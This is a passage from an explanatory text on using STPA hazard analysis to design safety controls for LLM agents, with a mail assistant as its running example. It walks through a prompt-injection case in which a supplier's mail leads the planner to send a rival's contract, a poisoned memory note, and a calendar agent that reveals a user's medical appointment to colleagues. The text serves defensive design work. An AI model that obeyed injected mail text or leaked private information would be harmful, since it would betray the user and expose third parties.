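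Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, meaning that every unsafe control action belongs to one of them. An analyst can still miss some of the circumstances that make an action unsafe. They also suggest asking whether each of an action's parameters could be too small, too large or in the wrong direction. For example, an email could include a whole conversation when the customer needed one sentence, or go to the wrong person.

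The circumstances have to be facts, not the controller's beliefs. "The planner sends a contract when it wrongly believes the employee has agreed" mixes the unsafe action with one possible cause, and could distract the analyst from other causes. STPA considers the worst case, so the analyst records an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists. The harmful mail, for example, stays in the table even if there is an approval step.

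With nine control actions, the mail assistant has 9 × 4 = 36 combinations to consider, compared with 84 questions from STRIDE. Each combination takes more thought, however, because the analyst has to supply the circumstances.

### A constraint for the harness

Reversing the second row of the table gives a rule for the planner, which must not send a contract to anyone the employee hasn't authorised. The model may break that rule, so the team should assign it to the harness:

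> Refuse any mail containing text from a contract unless the employee's own request or approval names every recipient.

This stops the supplier's trick. It also stops the day-8 mail, because the employee named the customer but not the outside address that the assistant added from its saved note. The harness would need labels like those described earlier to recognise contract text after the model has reworded it.

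The harness is also a controller, so its new ability to refuse needs the same analysis. Suppose the employee writes "send the contract to their lawyer" without giving an address. The assistant finds the right address in an earlier email, but the harness refuses to send the contract, and the customer misses the signing deadline. This is the first type of unsafe action, and it leads to H2. The harness should therefore prompt the employee immediately instead of refusing silently.

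An unsent email needs a different kind of rule. The harness can't make the model write a good reply, but it can record the noon deadline and warn the employee if no reply has gone out by 11:30.

### Tracing a false belief to an injected mail

The fourth step is to find the causes, by writing scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. For the stolen contract, the analyst could work backwards like this:

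1. The planner requests a mail that sends the rival's contract to the supplier.
2. In fact, the employee has asked only for a summary of the morning's mail.
3. The action would make sense if the employee wanted the supplier to have the contract, so this is the false belief to explain.
4. The supplier's mail contains text that supports the belief, and the harness has put it in the same context as the employee's request.
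5. Anyone who can send the employee mail can put such text there.

According to Leveson and Thomas, a process model can become wrong when the controller receives false feedback, misinterprets or ignores correct feedback, receives feedback too late, or never receives it. The supplier's mail is genuine, so here the controller has misinterpreted correct feedback.

For the archiving note, the fourth step in the trace leads to persistent memory instead of a mail. The planner requested that note on day 1, so the analyst has to trace that earlier action back to the correspondent's mail. The two sessions form one loop, in which an action on day 1 produces the feedback for day 8.

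The trace is less certain for a language model than for the spacecraft, because engineers could inspect the spacecraft's software. The model's false belief in the third step is a hypothesis, which the team can test by calling the model repeatedly. The control algorithm is also harder to explain. An analyst would examine a human controller's training and written procedures, but with a model the analyst can read the developer's instructions and usually cannot examine how the provider trained it.

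### A calendar agent that leaks without an attacker

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies part of STPA to an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. The agent can list and change events and send mail. In the paper's example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why.

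To anticipate such cases, Doshi and colleagues list the people affected and what each of them values, and then turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, and the colleagues value prompt notice of changes. These become two precise rules:

- Every mail must leave out information that is private from its recipient.
- After every change to an event, the agent must send one mail to each person attending.

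The second rule requires an action, whereas most controls in earlier sections only forbid actions. A program outside the agent would check each tool call and block it, require it, allow it or ask the user.

The two rules can conflict. One strict way to protect privacy, which Doshi and colleagues mention, is to forbid the agent from sending mail after it has listed the calendar's events. But if the agent has to list events to find a scheduling conflict, it could never send the notices that the second rule requires. A team that looked only for leaks might choose the strict rule and miss this problem.

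Doshi and colleagues checked their design in Alloy, a program that searches a formal model for runs that break a rule, up to a set length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found leaks. With them it found none, and harmless rescheduling was still possible. They left the enforcement program itself for future work, so the result depends on correct privacy labels and is only weak evidence about a working agent. They also limit their approach to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to write precise requirements for a general one, and the mail assistant is already broader than their example.

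### Models, validators and people as controllers

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses language models to write STPA analyses. The controllers are the model, the validators that check its output, a component that compares several models' answers, an export gate and an engineer. The hazards include a report emailed with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the analysis, much as the supplier's mail steers the mail assistant.

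The analysis led to eight rules for the tool, each linked to the code that enforces it. For example, the export gate blocks emails and PDFs until the validators find no errors, but always saves a copy that the engineer can read and correct. The engineer can override the gate by giving a reason, which the tool records. The tool accepts any text, so a busy engineer could override the gate without thinking.

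Tetteh and colleagues then had the tool analyse its own design. It recovered all eight rules with two stronger models and three with a weaker pair. They counted a rule as recovered if the output matched certain wording, so a rule could count even if the analysis mentioned its subject but got it wrong.

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) use STPA to decide which controllers a system should have. Their example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails and has almost no safeguards beyond its instructions. With help from GPT-4o, they listed 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. They then designed controllers for three of the hazards, including a monitoring dashboard.

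Analysing the new controllers exposed further problems. Nothing ensured that anyone would look at the dashboard, or keep looking at it after many alerts. The data scientists who maintain the chatbot could also switch to a new model without checking how it works with the rest of the system. The mail assistant's provider could make the same mistake, which a control structure can represent as taking the action "replace the model" too early.

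*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts for finding AI-related causes in each part of the control loop. In its framework, an AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process. The mail assistant's planner is both, since it directs the tools and the employee directs it. The framework doesn't yet fully cover systems with several AI agents, or controllers that combine people and AI, so it would be of limited help with Schneider's four customer-service agents.

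None of these studies measures whether STPA finds more problems in an LLM agent than a DFD with a good threat list.

### The amount of work

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, estimate that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios:

20 × 4 = 80 unsafe actions

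80 × 4 = 320 scenarios

By the same arithmetic, the mail assistant's nine control actions would produce 36 unsafe actions and 144 scenarios. Raeisdanaei and colleagues describe the growth as potentially exponential, but in this calculation it is proportional to the number of control actions.

The 320 may also be too high. Two of the four kinds of scenario concern commands that go wrong after the controller issues them, and Leveson and Thomas start those from the control action rather than from each unsafe version of it. Counting those two kinds once per control action gives 80 × 2 + 20 × 2 = 200. But an analyst can find several unsafe actions of one type, so neither figure is a maximum.

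Leveson and Thomas say that STPA has cost much less than older safety-analysis methods such as fault trees, and has found everything those methods found and more, though they are promoting their own method. Hong and colleagues compare STPA with ordinary software development and consider it slow and dependent on experts. Both claims could be true, since an aircraft manufacturer already pays for hazard analysis and the developers of an office assistant usually don't.

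Language models can reduce the work. Hong and colleagues used them to analyse all 145 losses for hazards in a few minutes for less than $2. But someone has to review the output, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier evaluations in which about half or less of the models' output was correct.

### Attackers, and problems that each diagram misses

For security, Leveson and Thomas have the analyst also ask, in the fourth step, whether an adversary could introduce a flaw into the control algorithm, or inject, fake, alter, intercept or read the commands and feedback. The analyst learns where to look but not which techniques attackers use. With STPA, as with the insider analysis, a team can identify the theft of the contract without learning that a sentence in an email could cause it, so the team still needs a threat list.

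| Problem | DFD with STRIDE | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant forgets to send a delivery date | Easy to miss, because nobody has blocked the service | "Send mail" not provided when needed |
| The assistant tells colleagues about a medical appointment | Information disclosure, though the question usually suggests eavesdropping | "Send mail" provided when harmful |
| The employee and the assistant send a customer different prices | No matching question | Two controllers acting without feedback about each other |
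| A thief copies a backup of the mailbox | Information disclosure at the data store | Easy to miss, because no controller in the diagram acts |
| The model provider's staff read the context | Information disclosure on the flow to the model | Found only if the analyst asks who can read the feedback |

The first three problems can occur without an attacker. STPA finds them because it starts from losses and includes people as controllers. The DFD is better for the last two because it shows every place where data is stored or sent, whether or not anyone uses that data to make a decision. A team could add the backup to the control structure by drawing the administrator who makes it, but the team would first have to know the backup exists.
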